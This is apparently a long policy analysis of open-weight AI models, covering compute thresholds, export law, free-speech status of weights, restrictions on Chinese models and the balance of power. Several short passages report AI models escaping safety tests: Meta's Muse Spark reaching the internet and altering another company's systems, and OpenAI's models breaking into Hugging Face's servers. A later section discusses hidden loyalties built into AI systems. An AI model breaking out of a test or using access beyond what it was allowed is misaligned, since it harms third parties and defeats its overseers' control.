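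DeepSeek-V3 falls below every threshold. Its training used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Yet it was one of the strongest open-weight models of its time, and DeepSeek built R1 on it with comparatively little further training.

Kimi K3 is harder to place because Moonshot has not disclosed how much text it used. With 104 billion active parameters, K3 would reach the EU threshold at:

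10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 104 × 10⁹) ≈ 16 trillion tokens

DeepSeek used almost that many tokens to train V3, a smaller model, so K3 probably crossed the EU threshold. Reaching the American threshold would have taken 160 trillion tokens or a very large amount of later training.

Most recent Claude models also fall below the state thresholds, if Anthropic's account of its own training runs is right. This has limited effect in California, because a company that has trained even one model above 10²⁶ operations counts as a frontier developer there and must follow the rules that apply to the whole company. But it doesn't have to publish the law's report for new models below that threshold.

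### What weakens the thresholds

Any fixed compute threshold becomes less useful as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls sixfold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year. In two years it will take 2.8 × 10²⁴, which is well below the EU threshold. Distillation can reduce the compute further for developers that follow a leader.

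Whether lawmakers should respond by lowering the threshold depends on which models they want it to cover. If some level of hacking ability is dangerous whoever has it, the threshold has to fall as developers need less compute to reach that level. If the aim is to examine only the newest and least understood models, it should rise as leading developers use more compute. Under the EU Act, the European Commission can change the threshold, and it can designate a model below it on other grounds, including the model's test results and number of users. It could treat a model like DeepSeek-V3 as a systemic risk despite its modest training run. California's law requires officials to review its definitions every year.

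Distributing a training run across many sites can make its total compute harder to check, but it does not take the run below a legal threshold, because the laws count total operations wherever the chips are. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, from September 2025, reports that two researchers, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, think fears about distributed training are overstated. Only about a dozen companies owned datacentres that could supply enough compute for a frontier model, even across several sites. Governments could follow those companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies already know which customers rent large amounts of compute. The construction needed for long-distance fibre is also hard to hide.

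Reinforcement learning could weaken that argument, since a developer could spread it over smaller sites without special fibre. Volunteer networks also raise a legal problem, because there may be no single company in control of the training run. They don't yet undermine the compute thresholds, since Covenant-72B, the largest model trained this way so far, used about a twentieth of the EU threshold.

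### Why export rules barely touch published weights

American export rules generally don't apply to technology and software that someone has made public without restricting further distribution. Posting a file on an open website normally counts as making it public. A company may therefore need a licence to give secret weights to one foreign customer, but it usually doesn't need one to publish the same weights for everyone. Officials mostly had journal articles and open-source programs in mind, and the exclusion made sense for those.

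The Biden administration followed this logic when it tried to control weights directly. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created an export category for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but excluded published weights. The Trump administration never enforced the rule. Morrison Foerster notes that the administration's November 2026 rule on rented chips formally removed the category, so the export rules no longer list model weights separately. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that such controls can still work after publication, but only at certain chokepoints. Chips are the obvious chokepoint for models too large to run on ordinary computers.

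### Are weights speech?

Any American law that stopped developers from publishing weights would also face a constitutional challenge. The First Amendment makes it very hard for the government to require permission before someone speaks. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the requirement that he get an export licence to publish encryption software. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that his source code was speech and that the licence requirement unlawfully restrained it, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. Another appeals court found in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code.

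It is uncertain whether weights would get the same protection. Programmers write source code partly for one another to read, whereas weights are billions of numbers produced by a training program, and nobody can learn much by reading them. But researchers study weights and publish what they find, and a court might regard choosing what a model will say as a form of expression.

*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building constitutional protections into any licensing system without waiting for courts to rule. In older film censorship cases, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly, submit to prompt review by a judge, and carry the burden of proof. The licence order behind the June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models would have done badly by that standard, though it concerned a hosted service rather than published weights.

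A foreign developer such as Moonshot has little claim to First Amendment rights when it publishes from abroad. Americans who want its weights have a stronger claim, because the Supreme Court held in 1965 that the government could not make people ask the post office to deliver communist literature from overseas.

### Open models under the EU Act

The EU Act sets lighter rules for open models until they become powerful. A developer that publishes weights under a free and open licence is exempt from the technical documents that other developers must prepare for regulators and business customers, but it must still have a copyright policy and summarise its training data. The exemption ends if the model poses systemic risk, and the developer then has the same duties as the maker of a closed model.

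K3 would probably not qualify for the exemption anyway. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that require some commercial users to get separate permission, as Moonshot's does for large hosting companies.

Some of the Act's duties for systemic-risk models, such as reporting incidents and securing the weights against theft, are poorly suited to open releases, so the Act has to work mainly before release. Under the guidelines, someone who later modifies the model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

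### The US review and the bills in Congress

The American government's voluntary review of new models apparently leaves out open-weight ones. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a group representing smaller technology companies. MacCarthy criticizes the exclusion using Meta as an example. During a safety test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a configuration error and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, which would apparently exempt it from the review even though it might behave the same way.

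Defenders of the exclusion argue that testing is pointless if users can strip out a model's safeguards. That is a good reason not to rely on the safeguards, but reviewers could still test the model with its refusals removed, as DeepSeek now does with some protections, and learn what an attacker would get.

Congress could make such reviews compulsory. In early December, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) counted three major proposals on frontier AI, none of them law. All three would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. For open-weight models, approval before release matters far more than any later power to block them, because nobody can recall copies of published weights. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions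 against third parties. That would be harder to apply to open-weight models, because a court would have to decide whether the developer's work or someone else's changes caused the harm.

### Proposals to restrict Chinese models

After Moonshot published K3's weights in July 2026, the Trump administration reportedly considered several restrictions on Chinese models. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes the main ones.

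| Proposal | Whom it would bind | What it would leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Putting Moonshot on the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations subject to extra export controls | Companies that supply Moonshot with American technology | Downloads of K3 |
| Making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models | American hosts | Private copies and foreign hosts |
| Financial sanctions | Americans and banks that do business with Moonshot | Copies already in circulation |

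Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations responded with a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models. They had commercial reasons to object, because Nvidia sells the chips that run these models and Microsoft offers K3 to its customers.

None of the proposals seems to have become policy by early December. The November rule targeted Chinese companies' access to chips and did not stop Americans from using Chinese weights. In September, Sharma found that every restriction Congress had enacted applied to the government's own purchasing. For example, the defence budget law of December 2025 required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. Such rules bind agencies and their contractors, but other companies can still use the models.

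A broader ban would be partly enforceable. MacCarthy points out that most people get weights from platforms such as Hugging Face or use them on rented servers, and that American law can reach both. A ban would therefore stop most ordinary Americans from using a model as large as K3, but it would do little against attackers overseas or anyone using a smaller model at home. Law-abiding companies would be affected most. That might be acceptable if the aim were to stop American businesses from depending on Chinese suppliers, but a ban is a poor way to prevent cyberattacks. MacCarthy accepts that controlling dangerous models beyond America's reach would take international cooperation, above all with China.

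### China's position

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot launched K3, the Chinese leader Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Many observers took this as a firm commitment to open weights, but Webster disagrees, because Xi's next main point was that AI should be secure and controllable, and he ended the speech with a warning about loss of control. China's regulation on generative AI likewise gives development and security equal emphasis. Webster concludes that the government wants both and has not decided how to balance them.

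Open releases have served China well so far. They put Chinese technology into products around the world, help start-ups attract investors and staff, and undercut American companies that charge high prices for closed models. The Chinese government could stop any Chinese company from publishing weights, so it evidently judged the risks of releasing DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable.

Webster doubts that fear of political dissent will change this. Anyone trying to reach a large online audience in China has to get past identity checks and surveillance, and the models are trained with some political limits. China's rules for AI services also apply to companies that host models for the Chinese public, regardless of who published the weights. Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to trigger a crackdown.

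The Chinese government is reportedly considering export controls on the weights of its developers' most advanced models. Unlike the American proposals, these controls would apply to developers before they publish the weights, while the government can still keep a model from spreading. They would cover DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and foreign users would be affected when these companies' next models were not released to them. DeepSeek's new policy of approving each release of weights separately would make compliance easier.

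## How compute and open releases shape the balance of power

Governments compete over chips and weights partly because they expect an early lead in AI to grow. A developer with more chips can build better models, earn more from them and buy more chips. Open-weight models interfere with this loop by lowering the prices a leader can charge.

### How a compute lead can grow

Extra chips let a developer train larger models and let its researchers try more ideas and drop the bad ones sooner. Lambert joked with researchers at Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, that an average researcher at OpenAI might have a few thousand H100-equivalents to work with, and they were shocked.

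Better models attract customers and investors, and developers need investors because they have to pay for chips long before the resulting models earn anything. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single funding round, according to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of countries that depend on foreign AI.

A lead doesn't always grow, though. Suppose each year's revenue pays for the next year's compute, and revenue is proportional to compute raised to the power a. A developer that starts with r times its rival's compute will, after n years, have this many times as much:

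r^(aⁿ)

If a is 1.2, a twofold lead in compute grows to 3.3-fold in three years. If a is 0.8, it shrinks to 1.4-fold. So a lead grows only if a developer with twice the compute earns more than twice as much.

This is plausible because customers pay a large premium for the best models. Wing Venture Capital's *Kimi* gives figures for gateways, services that pass developers' requests on to many models. Anthropic received 61 per cent of the spending for 32 per cent of the tokens, while open-weight models received under 4 per cent for 29 per cent. If both pairs of figures describe the same traffic, Anthropic's customers paid at least thirteen times as much per token as users of open-weight models.

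The developers with the most compute don't always have the best models. Google DeepMind probably used more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025, but in July 2026 Lambert ranked Google DeepMind's best model seventh, behind those of Moonshot and Zhipu AI.

AI systems that do AI research could make the loop much stronger. A developer has to hire human researchers one at a time, and rivals can hire them away. If a model can do the same work, the developer can get more research done by running more copies of it. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) lists some early signs. Anthropic was producing 80 per cent of its code with its own tool, Claude Code, and OpenAI had used GPT-5.6 Sol to cut the cost of serving its models by a fifth.

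Research requires testing ideas on chips as well as writing code. If AI made research labour cheap, chips for experiments would become the main limit, which would favour whoever had the most chips. A leader could also use its best model privately for months before outsiders could copy it. Wing thinks a few months' lead of this kind could become permanent.

### Where the loop leaks

Followers can copy what works and use better AI in their own research once it becomes available. Suppose a leader is three months ahead when AI doubles the speed of its research. If its follower continues at the old pace, after a year it will need another 15 months to reach the point where the leader is by then. But if the follower gets equally useful AI three months after the leader did, its research speeds up too and it stays three months behind, although those three months now represent twice as much progress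 as before.

An open-weight release can give that AI to every follower at once. Followers with few chips can't run as many copies of it, so they would probably still lose some ground.

A shortage of chips also pushes followers to use them more efficiently. Moonshot reported that changes to K3's design and training made it about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning compute into ability. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese developers had reorganised to cope with the shortage, but that adapting models to Chinese chips takes engineering time.

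OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so much of their revenue goes to cloud companies that build competing models and to Nvidia, which sells chips to any customer it legally can.

Finally, open-weight models limit prices. Any host can offer Kimi K3, so a closed developer can charge a premium only for what its own model does better. That premium is still large, but it shrinks whenever an open-weight model catches up on a task that many customers need.

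### Do open models weaken frontier investment?

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot launched K3, Dean Ball argued in a post that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist" because they deter spending on AI infrastructure. Ball is a former White House adviser and now OpenAI's head of strategic futures. In the post, which onusoz (2026) copied in full, he was also surprised that people who want faster AI progress support open-weight models.

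Lambert agrees with Ball that strong open models cut the profits that closed developers can reinvest, and that investors put in less money when they expect lower profits. But Lambert welcomes this, because he thinks it gives society more time to deal with new capabilities and leaves a few companies with less power. He also expects cheap open models to spread AI through ordinary businesses, which can adapt the models to their own work.

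Others reject the argument itself. Onusoz replied that open sharing of knowledge speeds up progress more than anything else. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* objects that Ball misunderstands how markets create value, and notes that he works for OpenAI. Part of this disagreement is about what should go faster, since open models could slow the training of the most expensive new models while speeding up the use of existing ones.

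Open releases have not visibly discouraged investment so far. OpenAI and Anthropic have greatly increased their spending on compute since DeepSeek's R1 showed how cheap a strong open model could be. Spending might have grown even faster without open competition, but a strong deterrent effect should be visible by now.

Ball also predicted that a world dominated by open models would end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as public infrastructure. He wrote that when he worked in government, supporters of faster AI progress had lobbied him for a federally funded datacentre costing at least $10 billion, so that start-ups could train models cheaply and give them away.

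Running open models doesn't require public money, since dozens of private hosts already compete to do it. Training them is harder to fund. Moonshot sells its own hosted service and requires large hosts to reach an agreement with it, but nobody has yet shown that such income can pay for frontier training year after year. Ball is therefore right that open developers need someone to fund them, though the funder could be a chipmaker, a cloud company or an investor instead of a state.

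### What open weights hand over

*Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA, found that its members valued control over their models and data. They could also predict their costs, because they paid for the hardware once. The study cites earlier research that found open releases rarely give users control over profits or governance.

The control users get from open weights becomes less valuable over time. If every developer stopped publishing weights today, people could keep using Kimi K3.1 Pro for as long as they liked. But in a year it would be about 15 months behind the best closed model instead of three, if closed models kept improving at the same rate. Its users could train it further, but few of them could afford to build its successor. The small number of companies that can train frontier models therefore decide whether open models stay close to the frontier.

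### Why companies publish weights

Free models increase demand for what some companies sell. Nvidia's chips run most open-weight models, whereas Google runs its closed models on chips of its own design. Nvidia also backed Reflection AI, which raised $2 billion in 2025 to build American open-weight models, according to State of AI. Cloud companies can charge for hosting open-weight models without paying to train them.

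An open release can also weaken a rival. When Meta published its Llama models, it gave away the kind of product that OpenAI and Google were trying to sell. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in 2024 that selling access to models was not the company's business model, and that it did not want to depend on a competitor's closed system.

Chinese developers published their models' weights mainly because they needed users. Lambert says this was the practical way to win attention, adoption and feedback, especially from companies around San Francisco. Ball adds that these models were behind the frontier, and few people would have paid for second-best models from China.

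Widespread use of its models can also give a country influence. Just Security's *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* reports that Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, and that developers have made more than 200,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. It argues that the country whose models others build on will shape technical standards and earn much of the resulting income. Downloads are a weak measure of this influence, because one person can download many models without using any.

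The Chinese government has made such influence part of its foreign policy. In its 2025 plan for AI, it promised to help countries in the Global South strengthen their AI capabilities, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. In the United States, Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising open weights would let other countries lead in open models.

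### Why they stop

These motives can change quickly, as Meta shows. In 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it released. Early in 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still described Meta as publishing the weights of its Llama models. By July, Meta's best model, Muse Spark 1.1, was closed.

Meta has since published Muse Spark Open under a custom licence. It also offers Muse Glimmer, which Hedlin cites as an open-weight model small enough for a personal device. Like Google and OpenAI, Meta now publishes some models and keeps its strongest ones closed. A likely reason is that a company spending tens of billions of dollars on AI gives up much more by publishing its best model than it did when it was mainly trying to undercut competitors.

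Alibaba has instead moved toward open releases. It used to offer its largest models only through its cloud, but just after K3's launch it announced that it would publish the weights of Qwen 3.8, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters.

A government can also stop releases. In early July, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu AI to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, possibly by barring public release (The Wire China, *Can China Keep Its AI Open?*, 2026). On 16 October, the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers the deployment abroad of models containing restricted technology, but not access through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

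*A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published later that month by the Center for a New American Security in Washington, treats the draft as a sign that Beijing may be moving away from its long support for open weights. The exemption for APIs makes that reading plausible. Foreign customers could keep sending requests to servers in China but might not be able to run the newest models themselves. Chinese companies would earn money from this access and could cut customers off. How far the rules would restrict open releases depends on whether the final version treats publishing weights as deployment abroad.

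### Countries without large datacentres

The United States and China have about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI, according to an index that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of public cloud services, in which only 39 countries had a public cloud region (a group of datacentres that anyone can rent from) and only 30 of those offered GPUs. In the survey's terms, countries with chips suited to training are the "Compute North", those with chips suited only to inference are the "Compute South", and those with no GPUs are "Compute Deserts".

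Most countries can't realistically join the frontier. Woodward and Rogoyski put the price of a cluster of 100,000 GPUs at $3 billion to $5 billion, before counting the staff and the experiments. They recommend cheaper forms of control:

| What a country can control | What it involves | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running models | Domestic datacentres for government and critical services | Tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars |
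| A national model | Further training of an open-weight model on local languages and subjects | Under $10 million per model |
| Testing and skills | Independent evaluation, and people who can adapt and operate models | Tens of millions of dollars a year |

Many governments already build on open weights. The index that Woodward and Rogoyski cite covers 139 government-backed projects outside the United States and China, of which 50 are language models. One of the index's co-authors writes in Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* that the developers of 40 of these models disclose how they built them: 17 from scratch, 19 from an existing open-weight model, and 4 both ways. So 23 of the 40 depend at least partly on someone else's training run.

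Running a private copy of a strong model is cheap for a government. Renting enough H100s to run Kimi K3 around the clock costs about $560,000 a year, at $64 an hour. One copy could serve only a small part of a national administration, and the chips might be abroad, but the copy would keep working if a foreign company or government cut off access to closed models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise countries to store lawfully obtained weights and keep enough capacity to run them.

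Open weights protect a country from sudden loss of service but not from falling behind. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns that Europe would only replace one dependency with another if it adopted Chinese models uncritically. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, compares open weights to the subsidised telecoms equipment that Chinese companies once supplied to countries such as Ethiopia, which then struggled to regain bargaining power over a network it depended on.

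The comparison is only partly convincing. Telecoms equipment needs parts and updates from its maker, but anyone with suitable chips can run K3, and American companies already do. A country that depends on Chinese datacentres, engineers and future models would be in a much weaker position than one that has only downloaded the model.

Countries can instead partner closely with the United States, but this has drawbacks too. The United Arab Emirates secured an American framework for a 5-gigawatt AI campus by accepting export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. Woodward and Rogoyski expect even allied countries to keep looking for alternatives. They cite Galileo, the satellite navigation system Europe built because it could not be sure that the United States would always share GPS.

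Gomes argues that restricting open weights would deepen this dependence and move AI use to places regulators can't see. He cites chip smuggling after the export controls, and a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using prohibited public AI tools. The smuggling supports his point reasonably well, but the survey is weaker evidence because employees who paste documents into a chatbot are mostly using closed models that someone else hosts.

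As an alternative to restriction, Gomes proposes chips that keep a secure record of large training runs and must report regularly to a licensing authority. An international body similar to the nuclear inspectorate would oversee the system, and regional authorities would do much of the checking. Existing chips would remain outside it for years. The system would also give new power to whoever controls the licences, so smaller countries would need a real say in running it.

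### The July 2026 exchange

K3's launch made these interests visible. American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models, and on 22 July the Little Tech Association wrote to the White House and the Commerce Department on behalf of 179 founders and companies. It asked for safeguards based on a model's capabilities and deployment rather than on whether its weights are public.

Two days later, a group that included Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta published a second letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026), with 25 signatures. The letter concedes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that closed models can also be breached, misused or fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that concentrating advanced AI in a few closed models creates "a small number of single points of failure".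 It also argues that defenders need models of comparable ability if attackers use advanced AI, and that open weights let many more people look for faults and develop safeguards.

The letter asked the government to avoid early restrictions on open models and to give start-ups and researchers more access to compute. It also defended distillation as a normal technique but accepted that unlawful copying from closed models was a legitimate concern.

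Nearly all the first signatories had a commercial reason to support open weights:

| Signatories | Their interest |
|---|---|
| Nvidia, Dell Technologies | Sell chips or servers to people who run their own models |
| Microsoft, IBM, Telnyx | Sell hosted models or computing capacity |
| Meta, Mistral, Reflection, Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs | Develop open-weight models |
| Hugging Face, Arena | Distribute or rank models, many of them open |
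| The Linux Foundation, Mozilla | Non-profit groups built around open-source software |
| Box, CrowdStrike, Palantir, Perplexity, Replit, ServiceNow | Build products on AI models and gain from cheaper ones |
| Mariana Minerals | A mining company that can use AI without selling models |
| Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital, Y Combinator, American Innovators Network | Invest in or represent start-ups that use or build open models |

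Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a later copy of the letter, has well over 200 names, including Google, Amazon and OpenAI. Google and Amazon rent out chips and host other companies' models, so they can profit whether customers choose open or closed models. OpenAI has less to gain because, although it has published some weights, it earns its money from closed models. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a report that OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing for the opposite position in Washington the week the letter appeared.

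Anthropic did not sign. It sells only closed models, so every strong open-weight model competes with its main business, and it was preparing to go public. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, was among those who accused it of using safety to protect that business. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* points out that Google and OpenAI still depend on the same business model.

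In a post published by Anthropic on 27 July, Amodei replied that the company had never asked for a ban on open weights. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He argued that this danger doesn't depend on whether the weights are public. The worst case might be a model that a state trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services.

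His second fear is misuse, especially in biology, where he expects attackers to gain more than defenders. Open-weight models may make this worse, but banning American businesses from using them would not help, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

Amodei instead called for the United States to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, deter large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The testing would have to be global to work, and he thought China might agree because biological weapons threaten China too.

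Anthropic would benefit from the first two policies because they would slow down its cheapest competitors. But Amodei opposed a ban on Chinese models, even though a ban would have helped Anthropic more directly, and his opposition is evidence that he was not only protecting sales.

His claim that China can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips is less certain. It relies on scaling laws, which relate compute to ability when developers use similar methods. A developer with better methods can make up for some missing compute, as Moonshot did with K3. It is much harder to overtake a leader that has far more chips and can copy those methods, so he is probably right as long as American developers keep learning from others.

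The June suspension of Anthropic's models had cut off customers everywhere at once, which supported the signatories' point about single points of failure. Palantir responded to the suspension by urging its customers to use open weights so that they could "control their fate", Lawfare reports. Then on 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face's servers, which showed that keeping weights private does not keep a model contained.

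The claim about defenders is weaker. K3 had just done much worse than the best closed models in the British and American hacking tests, so a defender who relied on it would have missed attacks that those models could find. Vetted access to closed models serves defenders better, if the developer approves them and the government doesn't intervene.

### Is AI safer in few hands or many?

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term, because it lets more people use what already exists. He worried most about a close race to build very advanced AI. A developer with a long lead can pause to make its system safer, but openness shortens leads, and a developer with close rivals may lose the race if it pauses. If open-weight models lag by three months, a leader can do about three months of extra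 safety work before one of them matches what it has already released.

Bostrom also saw a benefit in openness, because it makes AI harder for a small group to monopolise. He thought such a group was more likely to gain a decisive advantage from an algorithmic breakthrough than from controlling most of the world's computing power, so sharing algorithms would spread influence widely. Compute has since become far more important and more concentrated, with five companies owning 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025. Sharing algorithms and weights still helps, but it spreads less power than it would if chips were easy to get.

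*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes what a monopoly on advanced AI could lead to. Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse to cooperate. Advanced AI could replace many of these people. The study identifies three dangers: leaders could build AI workforces loyal only to them, someone could build secret loyalties into systems that others trust, and a small group could have exclusive access to AI abilities such as weapons design or hacking. Automating AI research would increase the third danger by letting one project get far ahead of the others.

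Open weights reduce that danger because other people can get similar abilities after a delay. They help less if the leader has far more chips, since a group that can run a million copies of a model has a large advantage over one that can run a thousand. They do nothing about loyalties built into a military system, and an open-weight model could contain a hidden loyalty too. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing dangerous abilities with several trusted institutions, so that no leader has them alone. This would avoid giving criminals the same abilities, but it requires institutions that the leader can't control.

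Concentration also has an advantage, because a few developers can agree on limits more easily than many. On 28 July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. If each developer had a 90 per cent chance of keeping to an agreement on limits, independently of the others, three developers would all keep to it 73 per cent of the time, but ten would do so only 35 per cent of the time.

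Open weights make an agreement harder to enforce, because anyone with enough chips can continue training a published model. Moonshot's progress from K3 to K3.1 Pro shows how much further training can add. But an agreement mainly has to bind companies that can train new frontier models, and publishing weights doesn't create many more such companies. The hardest part would be getting American and Chinese developers to trust each other, which they would have to do even if every model were closed.

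Lambert favours keeping the strongest models closed and letting open-weight models follow several months later. He thinks publishing the weights of Claude Mythos in July would have done relatively little harm, but he expects stronger models to be more dangerous. He thinks the delay would give people time to prepare. A delay of several months is a reasonable compromise for software, where companies with access to the closed model can find and fix many flaws in that time. It offers much less protection in biology, where defences take far longer to build.
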